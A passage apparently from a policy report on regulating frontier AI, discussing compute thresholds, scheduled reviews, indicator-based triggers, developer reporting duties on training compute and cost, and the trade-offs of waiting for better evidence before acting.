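A legislature can build the same flexibility into a law by requiring a review on a fixed date. Writing future threshold values into the law is riskier. Suppose a law of July 2025 had set its compute threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and raised it fourfold every year to match the trend. In July 2026 the threshold would have been 2 × 10²⁶, two-fifths of the largest known run. In July 2027 it will be 8 × 10²⁶, and if the largest run hasn't grown by then, the law will cover nobody. A yearly review that uses the latest measurements avoids this. It also helps if the threshold expires unless officials renew it, because then they can't avoid a decision by doing nothing.

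Triggers respond faster than reviews. The law specifies an indicator, a level and an action, such as enlarging the supervisory office when a certain number of developers have a model within six months of the best one. The level has to be low enough to leave time to act:

trigger level = capacity − yearly growth × years needed to expand

Suppose the office can supervise ten developers, the number of developers grows by three a year, and hiring takes 18 months. The trigger should then be set at five developers (10 − 4.5, rounded down). The law should also name the tests and the body that runs them. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag moved from four months to six when Epoch changed one statistical rule, and a change like that could set off a trigger even if the industry stayed the same. Officials could reduce false alarms by requiring two readings in a row, but this would delay their response.

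Both reviews and triggers need data that developers increasingly keep private. A reporting requirement would supply this data and improve the next forecast. For each large model, developers could tell the regulator the compute used in the final run, the total compute used in the research behind it, and the cost. The regulator could then publish only the size of the largest run and the number of runs in each tenfold band of compute. These figures would let Kumar and Manning replace their guess about the largest-model share with a measurement, and rivals would learn little about any one company.

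The duty has to specify how to count, because the method changes the result. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in electricity and lost chip value, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Using cloud rental prices gives results about twice as high as their main method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only two earlier sets of public guidelines for this kind of accounting, one of them from an industry body. Caputo also recommends more transparency, partly so that regulators can find out what limits progress if pre-training stops being its main source.

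### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Officials could also wait until they know what the industry will look like. In the example, a government that knew the future would always choose the better office, for an expected benefit of £89 million a year instead of £68 million. If it could learn the answer by waiting one year without any office, it would give up £68 million to gain £21 million in every later year. Waiting would therefore pay off only after more than three years, and by then the industry might have changed again.

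Waiting does more harm if something irreversible happens in the meantime, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Scharre argues that if governments wait for concrete harm before regulating, they will almost certainly act too late, because AI develops faster than they legislate and models spread quickly. If a law takes two years to write and put into force, developers who are eight months behind can match the model that caused the harm well before the law applies.

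Acting early has drawbacks too, as the European Union's outdated compute threshold shows. Waiting makes most sense for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, such as building a large regulator or committing to a treaty with fixed limits. There is little reason to delay a reporting requirement, because without one the government may know no more about the industry in a year than it does now.
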